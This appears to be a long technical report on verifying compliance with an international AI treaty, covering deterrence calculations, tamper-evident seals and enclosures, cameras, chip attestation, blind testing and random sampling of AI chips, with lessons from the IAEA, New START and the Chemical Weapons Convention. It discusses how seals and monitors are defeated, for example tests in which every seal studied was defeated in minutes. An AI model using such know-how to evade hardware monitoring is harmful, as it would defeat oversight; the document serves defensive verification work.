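A verifier would rather prevent violations than find them. Avenhaus and Krieger show how the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the expected delay before discovery, if discovery is certain by the end of the year. Suppose hidden computing is worth $10 million a month to an operator who reacts to visits. With no interim visit, the penalty on discovery has to exceed $120 million to make cheating unprofitable. One perfect visit in the middle of the year lowers this threshold to $60 million, and two evenly spaced visits lower it to $40 million. A larger penalty gives the verifier more choice of dates. With one visit and a penalty of $80 million, any date between the end of the fourth month and the end of the eighth would deter cheating.

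If the violator can finish and remove the evidence, discovery is no longer certain, and deterrence depends on how likely it is. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied this problem in cryptography, where several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Designers had usually assumed either that everyone would follow the procedure or that some would break it regardless of the consequences. Protecting against such determined cheaters was too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many companies and governments, which fear embarrassment and loss of reputation.

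A deterrence factor of 0.5 means that the honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least 50%. In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation, and the other opens one of them at random to check it. Preparing ten versions raises the factor to 0.9. A cheater who escapes detection may learn the other party's secrets.

The detection probability has to apply to each tampering attempt. An adversary who behaves honestly 99% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time overall, even if every attempt is detected. A verifier of AI enclosures therefore needs to know the chance of finding tampering when it happens. The share of all inspections that find something is a poor guide to that chance.

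Aumann and Lindell describe the cheater as weighing the risk of discovery against the benefits. Cankaya turns this into a condition for deterrence:

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

With the 23% chance of discovery calculated for 10 days of tampering, the penalty has to be more than 4.3 times the gain. For a single day, it has to be 38 times the gain. Both figures apply if the violator keeps the gain after discovery, as a thief with a copy of the weights would. If discovery cancels the gain, for example because the verifier can have a half-trained model deleted, a penalty of 3.3 times the gain is enough in the 10-day case.

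Deterrence works better against violations that take a long time. An operator who needs to tamper for 100 days has a 93% chance of being caught under the same schedule, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter them. This supports using random inspections against large hidden training runs, but is much less reassuring about someone who needs to enter a weight store only once.

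### Why deterrence might fail

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of d, and the estimate may be too high if an attacker can practise on copies of the equipment. A test might show that inspectors find 80% of attempts across a range of methods. But an attacker who has tried the same methods in private will choose the one that inspectors never find, so the relevant d could be close to zero. It will be just as low on later attempts, so a long campaign will be little riskier than a short one.

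Cankaya proposes using several layers, since an attacker then has to defeat all of them at once, every time. If a seal check misses 20% of attempts and a separate camera review misses half, together they miss 10%, again assuming that their misses are independent. An attacker who can work out of the camera's view has defeated it completely, leaving only the seal. Open competitions to break the equipment would help the verifier find weaknesses before attackers do, but they can't show what a state laboratory has discovered and kept secret.

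Penalties may also be too weak to deter cheating. Embarrassment might deter a company that depends on its customers' trust, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a hidden model may think that advantage outweighs any penalty the other side could credibly impose. The government would then gain from cheating even if discovery were certain, so the verifier would need to discover it early enough to stop the project. This is the most serious objection for a treaty between rivals, since it cannot be resolved by changing T or d.

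Even a violator who fears punishment may expect to avoid it by blaming an accident. As Cankaya points out, a failed check does not show whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Suppose an inspector checks 900 seals every month, and one check in a thousand finds a seal that has broken by accident. That leaves about 11 broken seals a year to explain. If tampering happens once in ten years, it will account for fewer than 1% of the broken seals, and the operator's claim that a seal broke by accident will nearly always be true.

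Doubt about intent reduces the chance of punishment. If the verifier could prove intent in only a quarter of the cases it detected, the 23% chance in the earlier example would fall to about 6%, and the penalty would have to be 17 times the gain. Punishing every broken seal would lead to false accusations that would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice.

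Cryptographers face the same difficulty. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, an honest party in the basic covert model may know that the other side cheated but be unable to convince a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that cheaters fear public humiliation or legal action far more than private discovery, so even a small chance of detection would deter them. The mathematics does not prove this belief about behaviour. For a physical seal, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that other governments could examine, such as the broken seal and records that both parties signed when they attached it.

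### Sabotage at Doel 4

An operator can find the damage without finding the culprit, as happened at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in northern Belgium. On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve in its turbine system. About 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, which gives an estimated repair cost of 30 million euros. The reactor shut down automatically, but the loss of oil had already caused what its owner, Electrabel, called "significant damage" to the high-pressure turbine (World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* (2014)).

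The Belgian regulator concluded that someone had probably opened the valve deliberately, and it found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. Electrabel told World Nuclear News that the valve was undamaged (*Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*). An inspector could therefore see that the valve was open, but could not tell from it who had opened it or why.

Investigators had little other evidence, because the plant had no cameras near the valve and an inadequate badge system, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The case moved to federal prosecutors, who handle terrorism, but they never identified the person responsible. The sabotage was discovered almost immediately, yet the saboteur apparently escaped any penalty.

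Electrabel's *Doel 4* reports that the reactor restarted on 19 December, about four and a half months after the sabotage. By then 600 people had worked on the analysis and repairs. Electrabel added many cameras, put extra locks on major installations, closed some areas to staff, tightened access controls and gave everyone further security training. The regulator introduced a "four eyes" rule, under which staff can enter certain areas only in pairs. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports that the regulator applied the new measures to all of Belgium's nuclear power stations.

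Electrabel's new measures make it harder to reach the equipment alone and easier to find out afterwards who was there, which raises the chance of punishment. They do not include more frequent valve inspections. The oil was lost only 37 minutes after the valve was opened, so no practical inspection interval would have prevented the damage.

An AI site could copy most of these measures but would have to change the two-person rule. At Doel, the second person protects the company against a disloyal colleague. Under an AI agreement, the prover itself may want the enclosure opened and could order both of its employees to open it. At least one of the two people would therefore have to work for the verifier, and the prover would want the other to be its own employee.

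## Choosing seals, enclosures and cameras

A seal or sensor helps the verifier only if opening the enclosure leaves evidence that the operator cannot remove or forge. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) argues that no seal is best for every purpose. The choice depends on who might attack the seal, how serious a failure would be, how well the staff are trained, the door and its fastening, and how much time and money are available. Johnston worked on the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which produced much of the published evidence on how seals perform.

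### How the devices record an opening

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) call a seal passive if it never carries an electric current, and active if it does at some point in its use.

A good passive seal contains a random pattern, such as glitter set in clear resin or fine scratches inside a metal cap. The verifier photographs the pattern when attaching the seal and compares the photograph with the seal at the next visit. A replacement seal of the same model would have a different pattern. A printed serial number is weaker evidence because it is much easier to copy.

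An electronic seal often uses a loop of optical fibre that passes through the door's fastening. The seal sends light around the loop and records the time if the light stops. Inspectors can then check each recorded opening against the authorised repairs. A passive seal usually shows only that somebody has opened the door since the last visit. The electronic seal can also sign its log with a secret key, so the verifier can detect altered entries.

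A conductive mesh is a film of very fine wires wrapped around a device, often embedded in hard resin. A circuit inside continuously measures the wires' resistance, which changes if a wire is cut or shorted. The circuit can then erase the device's encryption keys within a fraction of a second. It needs a battery to keep working when the device is unplugged.

Some newer enclosures do without the battery by using a physically unclonable function, an object whose measurable response depends on tiny, random variations from its manufacture. The enclosure might be a cover with thousands of small electrical capacitances. The device measures them at each start and calculates its key from the result instead of storing it. If somebody has damaged the cover, the measurements change and the device cannot recover the key. The device still needs a live sensor to detect attacks while it is running, because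 the key is then in memory.

Radio sensing can protect a larger enclosure, such as a server's metal case. One antenna inside the case transmits a signal and another receives it. The reflections form a pattern that depends on everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting an object changes the pattern. Researchers have built prototypes that detect thin needles entering a working server. This method suits existing servers better than a mesh does because nobody has to wrap the components.

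A camera records people approaching an enclosure. If it signs each image along with the time and a sequence number, the verifier can detect an altered or missing image. The signature proves which camera took the image, but somebody could still have moved the camera or blocked its view. Inspectors therefore seal the camera's housing and check that the camera still covers the right area.

| Device | What inspectors check on site | What the verifier can read remotely | What needs a laboratory | What causes false alarms |
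|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive seal | Random pattern, wire and housing | Nothing | Older models and seals with doubtful damage | Heat that cracks or softens the material, rubbing from vibration, knocks during maintenance |
| Electronic seal | Log, battery and fibre loop | Openings and battery level | Suspected changes to the electronics | A flat battery, a bent fibre, a connector that heat or vibration has loosened |
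| Conductive mesh | Signed status, battery and visible damage | Signed status and battery level | Damage to the embedded wires | A flat battery, resistance that drifts with heat, bending when staff move the device |
| Unclonable or radio enclosure | A new measurement against the original one | The measurement, or only "pass" or "fail" | Unexplained changes in the response | Heat, fan vibration, a moved cable, a replaced part, a restart after power loss |
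| Camera | View, lighting and the seal on the housing | Signed images and any gaps between them | Suspected changes to the camera | Power loss, overheating, vibration that blurs images, equipment left in front of the lens |

A power cut can stop a camera and every mains-powered sensor in a room at once, but passive seals still work. A verifier who wants protection during a power cut should use at least one passive device or give the powered ones separate batteries.

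A false alarm is also more disruptive with a mesh than with a passive seal. If a passive seal cracks, an inspector has to examine one server. If a mesh trips by accident, it erases the keys, and the server stops until someone restores them. If each of the 900 servers at the example site had a mesh that tripped accidentally once in 50 years, 18 servers would stop each year. The operator could keep spare copies of the keys elsewhere, but those copies would need the same protection. Meshes are therefore easier to justify for a store of model weights, where stolen data cannot be recovered, than for every server.

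For radio and unclonable enclosures, the designer has to choose how much the response may change before the system raises an alarm. A small allowance causes false alarms whenever the room warms up, but a large one may let a small intrusion go undetected. Frequent readings make the choice harder. If 900 servers each take a reading every minute, they take about 473 million readings a year, so even one false alarm per million readings would produce about 473 false alarms.

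A trial of a single prototype reveals little about performance at this scale. Suppose the parties will accept one false alarm per server every ten years, or 90 a year across the site. If false alarms occur independently, the parties would need 30 server-years (such as 30 servers running for a year) without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. The trial servers should also have normal workloads, temperature changes and repairs, because most causes of false alarms are absent in a quiet laboratory.

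### Heat, repairs and identical servers

A rack with 72 current accelerators produces more than 100 kilowatts of heat, so it would overheat if simply closed inside an airtight box. An air-cooled enclosure needs vents that let air through without giving access to the equipment. Liquid cooling allows a more complete enclosure, but the pipes still pass through its walls, and their connections need regular maintenance. Putting the pumps and the connections most likely to leak outside the sealed area would reduce how often authorised staff have to open it.

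Repairs also use up seals. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 70 of the 900 servers need opening each month, so repairs take more than 800 new seals a year. Each new passive seal needs a photograph, and each opened radio enclosure needs a new measurement because a replacement part changes the radio reflections. An inspector who records a new seal under the wrong server's number will cause a false alarm at the next visit.

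Mix-ups are likely in a hall full of identical servers, so the verifier's record should link each seal to the server's serial number, its position and the list of parts inside. Otherwise, an inspector couldn't tell if an intact seal was on the wrong machine. Inspectors can scan machine-readable labels to find the right record quickly, but they still have to check the seal's random pattern.

Identical servers make some false alarms easier to diagnose. If every sensor in a row of servers drifts when the cooling fails, heat is the likely cause, but drift in only one server deserves closer attention. An operator might create a cooling problem to hide an intrusion, so inspectors should still examine a few servers from the affected row.

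The IAEA sometimes uses a laser curtain, which it describes as an efficient alternative to sealing each storage cask. The curtain covers an area where nuclear material is stored and detects anything that enters. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024. A laser curtain would suit a locked room of spare accelerators or a backup store of model weights, which people seldom enter. In a server hall, technicians working every day would set it off constantly.

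### How seals have performed in tests

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and resealing, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Breaking a seal does not count, since the next inspector would see the damage.

By this definition, the published results are poor. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 passive seals, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. The Los Alamos researchers defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia's team also defeated all 94 seals in another study, which included electronic ones. Most of the 94 were in widespread use, some for critical purposes.

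Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the defeats took between three seconds and two hours, and averaged four minutes. On average, a seal that cost one dollar more took less than one extra second to defeat. If that relationship held at higher prices, spending an extra $100 on each of 900 seals would cost $90,000 and delay an attacker by less than two minutes per seal.

The team kept adding to its sample. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco assessed 198 additional seals and reported new results for the earlier ones. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* describes a set of 244 seals whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. About 19% (roughly 46) had a role in nuclear safeguards. These samples almost certainly overlap, so adding their totals would count some seals more than once.

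The test conditions arguably favoured the attacker. Argonne's times are for one person who had already practised the attack thoroughly, so they exclude the time needed to develop it. A real attacker might also have to avoid guards and cameras. The newest dated study is from 2002, and the IAEA has since introduced seals that these results do not cover.

These objections are weaker for an AI agreement than for, say, a cargo container, because the operator can practise on copies of the seal and the site's guards may be on the operator's side. A verifier should therefore assume that an untested seal has a low detection probability, d, against a prepared operator, even if it works well against casual interference.

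The researchers were more hopeful about improving the seals, and in both early studies they thought that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many designs. Los Alamos also says that defeating seals, unlike defeating locks or safes, is "mostly about fooling people", so better training and inspection procedures might help as much as a better seal. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, recommends improved seals and tamper detection, along with adversarial vulnerability assessments, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

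There is less evidence on complete enclosures around AI hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), who proposed FlexHEG enclosures in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, were uncertain how much security such a design could achieve. They were working on a demonstration unit that would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

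### How the IAEA combines seals and cameras

The IAEA uses tens of thousands of seals despite these weaknesses. It combines them with other evidence, including cameras, radiation monitors, material accounting and visits. Where it needs extra assurance, it uses dual containment and surveillance, covering each plausible route to the material with two devices that work independently and do not share a way of failing. A seal and a camera can meet this condition, but two seals of the same model do not, because the same technique might defeat both. In the year to June 2025, the agency approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

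A second device also saves work after a failure. Suppose accidental damage makes the evidence from 1% of seals inconclusive each year, and camera records are inconclusive 2% of the time. With seals alone, a site with 900 servers would have to re-examine about nine every year. If the failures are independent and either device is enough to preserve continuity of knowledge, the site would have to re-examine only one server every five or six years.

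The camera has to take pictures often enough to catch someone tampering with the enclosure. One that takes a picture every ten minutes has a 40% chance of photographing someone who is there for four minutes, the average defeat time in the Los Alamos tests. One that takes a picture every minute would photograph that person about four times. The fastest defeat took three seconds, so a verifier worried about an attack that fast would need at least one picture every three seconds, or a camera that also covers the route to the enclosure.

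Inspectors then have to review the images, and a camera that takes one every three seconds produces 28,800 a day. The IAEA has approved machine-learning software for analyzing images at seven facilities in Canada and says it substantially reduces inspectors' review time. Such software needs to be tested for missed events, preferably on recordings of staged intrusions in the room the cameras cover.

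The agency's annual totals give an idea of the scale. The totals are for seals that inspectors verified during the year, and the number in place may differ.

| Year | Seals verified | Cameras maintained | Facilities monitored remotely | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 27,900 | – | – | IAEA |
| 2022 | 25,600 | 1,414 | 159 | IAEA |
| 2023 | 26,000 | 1,376 | 165 | IAEA |

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras for 2025, citing a video that the IAEA showed at the symposium.

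Checking one seal on each of 900 servers every month would mean 10,800 checks a year, about 45% of the IAEA's worldwide total. A site with 200,000 accelerators, eight to a server, would have 25,000 seals, so checking each once a year would exceed the IAEA's total. An AI verifier would need to seal larger units, check a sample, or read most seals remotely.

The IAEA is adopting equipment that reduces the work per seal. Inspectors used to send its older passive seals back to headquarters for verification. A new passive seal is gradually replacing them, and inspectors can verify it at the facility, while they can still examine the container and question the staff. A new electronic seal is also replacing an older model and was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. By then, the agency had also finished designing a wireless version.

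With remote transmission, inspectors do not have to travel to collect data, and the agency can notice deteriorating equipment early. It has also helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access. An AI operator may object to hundreds of devices sending data out of its building, since each connection could carry secrets. The devices could instead send their results to one gateway that both parties have examined, with a strict limit on the size and format of each message.

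The agency reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time. It calculates this from the number of failures per use, and credits backup equipment and preventive maintenance. The figure does not measure whether the devices would detect an intruder. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be inconvenient for frequent remote checks, because 900 electronic seals each reporting once a day would produce almost one failed report a day.

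Passive seals still have an advantage when inspectors lose access and communications, because they could provide evidence even after months without power or a network connection. In June 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA did not know how much of Iran's enriched uranium had survived or where it was. The agency's head said the first aim of any visit would be to check whether its seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

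Breaking seals or removing cameras ends continuity of knowledge, and with it confidence about what is happening at a facility, according to Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Outsiders now learn about North Korea's weapons programme only from satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data. Lost knowledge would be harder to recover for AI hardware, because inspectors can measure nuclear material again but cannot fully re-examine a chip.

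### Security certificates and reports from the chip

A vendor of sealed hardware may offer a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (devices that hold and use encryption keys). The standard has four levels of physical security.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Components of normal production quality |
| 2 | An opaque casing, with tamper-evident coatings or seals, or with pick-resistant locks on covers and doors |
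| 3 | A strong casing or hard coating, vents that prevent undetected probing, erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door, and protection or testing against abnormal temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | A detection envelope that erases unprotected keys after penetration from any direction, active protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

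Level 2 leaves evidence of tampering, but an inspector still has to find it. Levels 3 and 4 add an automatic response, which a store of model weights needs. Level 4 is better suited to the device that holds the keys to the weights, because a thief might break in somewhere other than the door.

The certificate applies to a specific module, not to the rack that contains it, and it does not give a value for d. Test laboratories check whether the design meets the listed requirements, but a rival state could spend years looking for a weakness that the requirements do not cover. The verifier can use certification to reject weak products, then test the remaining ones in the enclosure where it will use them.

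Many recent processors also support chip attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of what it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it calculates digital fingerprints of its software. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

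The verifier can request these reports every hour without sending anyone to the site. A missing report may mean that somebody has switched off or removed a server, and a changed fingerprint means that the software is different. But research from 2025 and 2026 on physical attacks implies that a verifier should not rely on attestation alone when the operator has physical access to the hardware. The enclosure protects the secret key that makes the reports believable, and the verifier can check the reports between visits to the enclosure.

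### How to estimate d with blind tests

The verifier can estimate d by having a separate team plant tampered seals among intact ones and counting how many the inspectors find. The test is blind if the inspectors do not know which seals are tampered with, or whether a given visit includes any.

The test conditions should match a real inspection as closely as possible. If one inspector has two eight-hour days to check 900 seals, each seal gets 64 seconds, including the walk to it. A test that gives inspectors ten minutes per seal at a well-lit desk would overestimate d. The planted seals should also be rare, because people tend to miss more targets when they seldom find one. With two planted seals a month, a site would complete 30 tests in 15 months. Ten similar sites together could complete them in six weeks.

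If the tests are independent and inspectors find all n planted seals, the verifier can be 95% confident that d is at least 0.05^(1/n). If inspectors miss some, the verifier calculates the lower limit from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of seals found.

| Tampered seals planted | Tampered seals found | Simple estimate of d | 95% lower limit for d |
|---|---|---|---|
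| 14 | 14 | 100% | 81% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 64% |

A cautious verifier would plan with the lower limit. In the earlier example of an operator who tampers just after a monthly visit, lowering d from 0.8 to 0.64 raises the average time to discovery from 37.5 days to about 47.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 24 successes came from ten tests each of three types of tampering, and inspectors found all ten of the first type, all ten of the second, and four of the third. An operator who knew this would choose the third type, for which the estimate of d is 40% and the lower limit is only 15%. The verifier should report results separately for each type and use the lowest result when setting the inspection interval. The testers also need enough time to invent new techniques, since testing only familiar ones will overestimate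 d.

The operator should not learn which tampered seals the inspectors missed. Testing at a mock site that the verifier controls would keep this private, although conditions there will differ somewhat from those in the operator's building. The verifier could run most of the tests at the mock site and a smaller number of simple tests at the real one to check that inspectors perform similarly.

The intact seals in the test provide an estimate of the false-alarm rate. If inspectors check 300 intact seals without a false alarm, the verifier can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With 10,800 checks a year, a rate just below that limit would produce more than 100 false alarms. The parties therefore need a larger trial before deciding how to handle false alarms.

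A manufacturer's figure usually measures something narrower than d. It might be the rate at which the reader confuses two randomly chosen seals, say once in a million comparisons. To estimate d, the verifier also needs to know how likely tampering is to disturb the seal, and how likely a tired inspector is to use the reader correctly and report the result. If tampering leaves the seal undisturbed in 10% of cases, and the inspector makes a mistake in 10% of the remaining cases, d cannot exceed 81%, even with a perfect reader.

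Manufacturers also have a reason to publish favourable results. Johnston warns that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate by a wide margin how hard their seals are to defeat. The verifier is a user too, so an outside team should design the tampering and score the results.

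## Choosing how many units to inspect and how much notice to give

Inspectors who cannot check every sealed unit in a large fleet can check a random sample. The sample will probably include some tampered units if the cheater had to tamper with many, but will probably miss the tampering if the cheater needed only one. The right sample size therefore depends on how many units a cheater would need to tamper with and on d, the chance that inspectors notice tampering in a unit they check.

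### Deriving the sample size

Suppose a cheater has tampered with k of the N units in a fleet, and inspectors check n units at random. The chance that they pick a particular tampered unit and notice the tampering is dn/N, so that unit escapes with probability 1 − dn/N. The chance that all k escape is about (1 − dn/N)^k. For the inspectors to find at least one with probability P, this has to equal 1 − P, which gives

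n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)) / d.

The IAEA (2022) gives the same formula, without d, for deciding how many items of nuclear material to verify. The table shows the results for a fleet of 10,000 units and a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered unit.

| Tampered units | Sample if inspectors never miss tampering | Sample if d is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible in one round |
| 2 | 7,760 | 9,700 |
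| 10 | 2,590 | 3,240 |
| 100 | 295 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 37 |

If only one of 10,000 units has been tampered with and inspecting it has a probability d = 0.8 of revealing the tampering, inspectors who check every unit have only an 80% chance of finding it. Sampling does not help when a site has only one weight store, so inspectors have to check it on every visit.

The required sample depends less on the size of the fleet than on the share of units the cheater has altered. If 1% of a million units have been altered, inspecting about 300 is enough, provided each inspection always detects tampering. That is almost the same number as for a fleet of 10,000. But if the cheater needs to alter only 100 units regardless of fleet size, the required sample for a million units rises to about 29,500.

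To choose k, the IAEA divides the amount of material that a state would need to divert by the average amount in each item. A verifier of AI hardware could do the same with computing time. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^25 operations took about 6.9 million chip-hours. A server with eight accelerators provides about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so an operator would need 100 servers to finish the run in a year, or about 400 to finish it in 90 days. With k at 400 and d at 0.8, a sample of 93 would be enough.

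The formula assumes that inspectors' misses are independent. This may be wrong if the cheater uses the same method on every server. If there is a 20% chance that inspectors cannot recognise the method, the chance of detection cannot exceed 80%, whatever the sample size.

### Who draws the sample, and when

The verifier should choose which servers to inspect, because an operator would choose clean ones. If the verifier names the servers a day ahead, the operator can restore or replace them. The operator should therefore first hand over a register with the serial number and position of every unit, and then stop moving equipment. The verifier should draw the sample only after that.

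The IAEA uses a similar order at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator sends operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, without knowing when inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the plant with the data. The agency sometimes inspects two facilities at the same time, so that a state cannot move material between them to have it counted twice. A company with two data centres could try to pass inspections at both by moving clean servers between them.

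The prover may suspect that a "random" sample is really a list of the servers with the most valuable secrets. To prevent this, each side could secretly write down a random number, and both could then reveal their numbers and use the sum to seed the draw, so that neither side could control the result. The prover should not be allowed to exclude servers of its choice, because excluding just 1% of the 10,000 servers would protect all 100 tampered ones.

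Inspectors also need to know that the register is complete, because they cannot sample a server that isn't on it. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving AI chips unique identifiers and estimating the most chips a factory could have made from its floor area or its number of lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon).

Repeated rounds raise the chance of detecting tampering if the evidence lasts and inspectors draw a new sample each time. Two rounds that each have a 95% chance of detecting it have a 99.75% chance together. The verifier can also split one large sample across several rounds. Four quarterly rounds of 93 servers have about the same chance of finding at least one of 100 tampered servers as one round of 370, although inspectors may not find it until the last round. Repetition helps much less with a single tampered server, which monthly rounds of 370 would have only a 30%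 chance of finding within a year.

### Shavit's proposal to sample AI chips

The idea of sampling AI chips in this way largely comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to detect whether anyone had used many chips for a forbidden training run.

In his design, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and record a digital fingerprint of the copy. The times would be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each recording. The operator would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, confirm the serial numbers, read the fingerprints, and check whether anyone had tampered with the recording mechanism. The operator would then have to show which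 training run had produced each fingerprint.

His formula has the same structure as the one above, but d is replaced by the chance that a chip records at least one fingerprint in 30 days. That chance is 95% for a chip that records one every ten days on average. The table gives some of his results for a 90% chance of catching a run on Nvidia H100 chips within 30 days of its end.

| Operations in the training run | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
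|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the operator, because inspectors then have more chances to sample each chip.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. He assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, which is an expectation and not a measured rate, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

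Some of his assumptions favour the cheater, such as that the operator would use the chips at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the operator would need two and a half times as many chips, and the number of inspections would fall to about 93,000. But the guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the part of a run below the limit does not prove a violation. The verifier can correct for this by planning with a lower limit, but that increases the sample.

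*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes that there are 2.5 billion usable chips and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Under these assumptions, a 90% chance of detection would require between 58,000 and 580,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the paper estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during physical inventories.

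Shavit expected most attacks on a chip's hardware to leave damage that inspectors would find. In later work, Harack et al. and Cankaya doubt that inspectors could find a well-executed attack. If they are right, inspecting more chips will not help catch such attacks.

Unregistered chips are another problem. Shavit accepted that his system could not cover small training runs or older chips that governments cannot find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators might do forbidden research in small secret data centres and then use large, monitored ones for the final training, so sampling would cover only that last step. Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to the same run, perhaps on their government's orders. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as a single fleet.

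A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would replace sampling with continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites. It compares this with US slaughterhouses, which may operate only when government inspectors are present. Continuous verification would catch short violations that a monthly sample might miss, but the prover would have to accept a permanent foreign presence.

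Sampling may work better at the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors test a small number of randomly selected new chips to confirm that they match the approved design. If a manufacturer has put the same flaw in every chip, every sample will contain it, and detection depends only on the quality of the test. But if the manufacturer altered one chip in 10,000, a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

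### How other inspection regimes choose their numbers

The IAEA's deadlines for detection largely determine how often it inspects a site, but its agreements also limit inspectors' time. The agency measures this time in person-days. A person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector, and even a short visit counts as a full one. A reactor or sealed store can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is at least 450. The agreements also require the agency to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

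The agency gives a week's notice of routine inspections at most sites, and at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more-enriched uranium. It may make some routine visits without notice. In states with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the agency can ask to see another building on a site its inspectors are already visiting, with as little as two hours' notice.

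The agency also chooses which items to check. It usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. If 100 of 10,000 units had been tampered with, inspectors would need to check 23, 70 or 228 units to reach these targets, assuming they never miss tampering in a unit they check. Even the 20% target can be useful if inspectors return often, because five independent rounds would have a 67% chance of detecting tampering at least once.

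New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sides made 18 visits a year to check each other's data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visiting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival, but it named the base only after its inspectors had landed. The host then had to declare how many warheads each missile at the base carried before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

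The quota was negotiated, not calculated from a target chance of detection. Inspections also depended on both governments continuing to cooperate. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally suspended its participation in them in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the United States apparently did not respond in time. An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens when inspections stop.

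Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors give less notice where the risk is higher. They give 48 hours' notice at plants that handle some of the chemicals closest to weapons use, and 120 hours at lower-risk plants. They can make at most two of these inspections a year at each plant, which limits the burden on industry. They select many of the lower-risk plants at random. A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection, which gives the suspected state only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

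Criminals sometimes replace payment terminals or attach devices that copy card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's payment-card standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses to keep a list of their terminals, inspect them periodically for tampering and substitution, and train staff to notice both. The business that owns the terminals decides how often to inspect them. It must inspect every terminal rather than a sample, according to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard.

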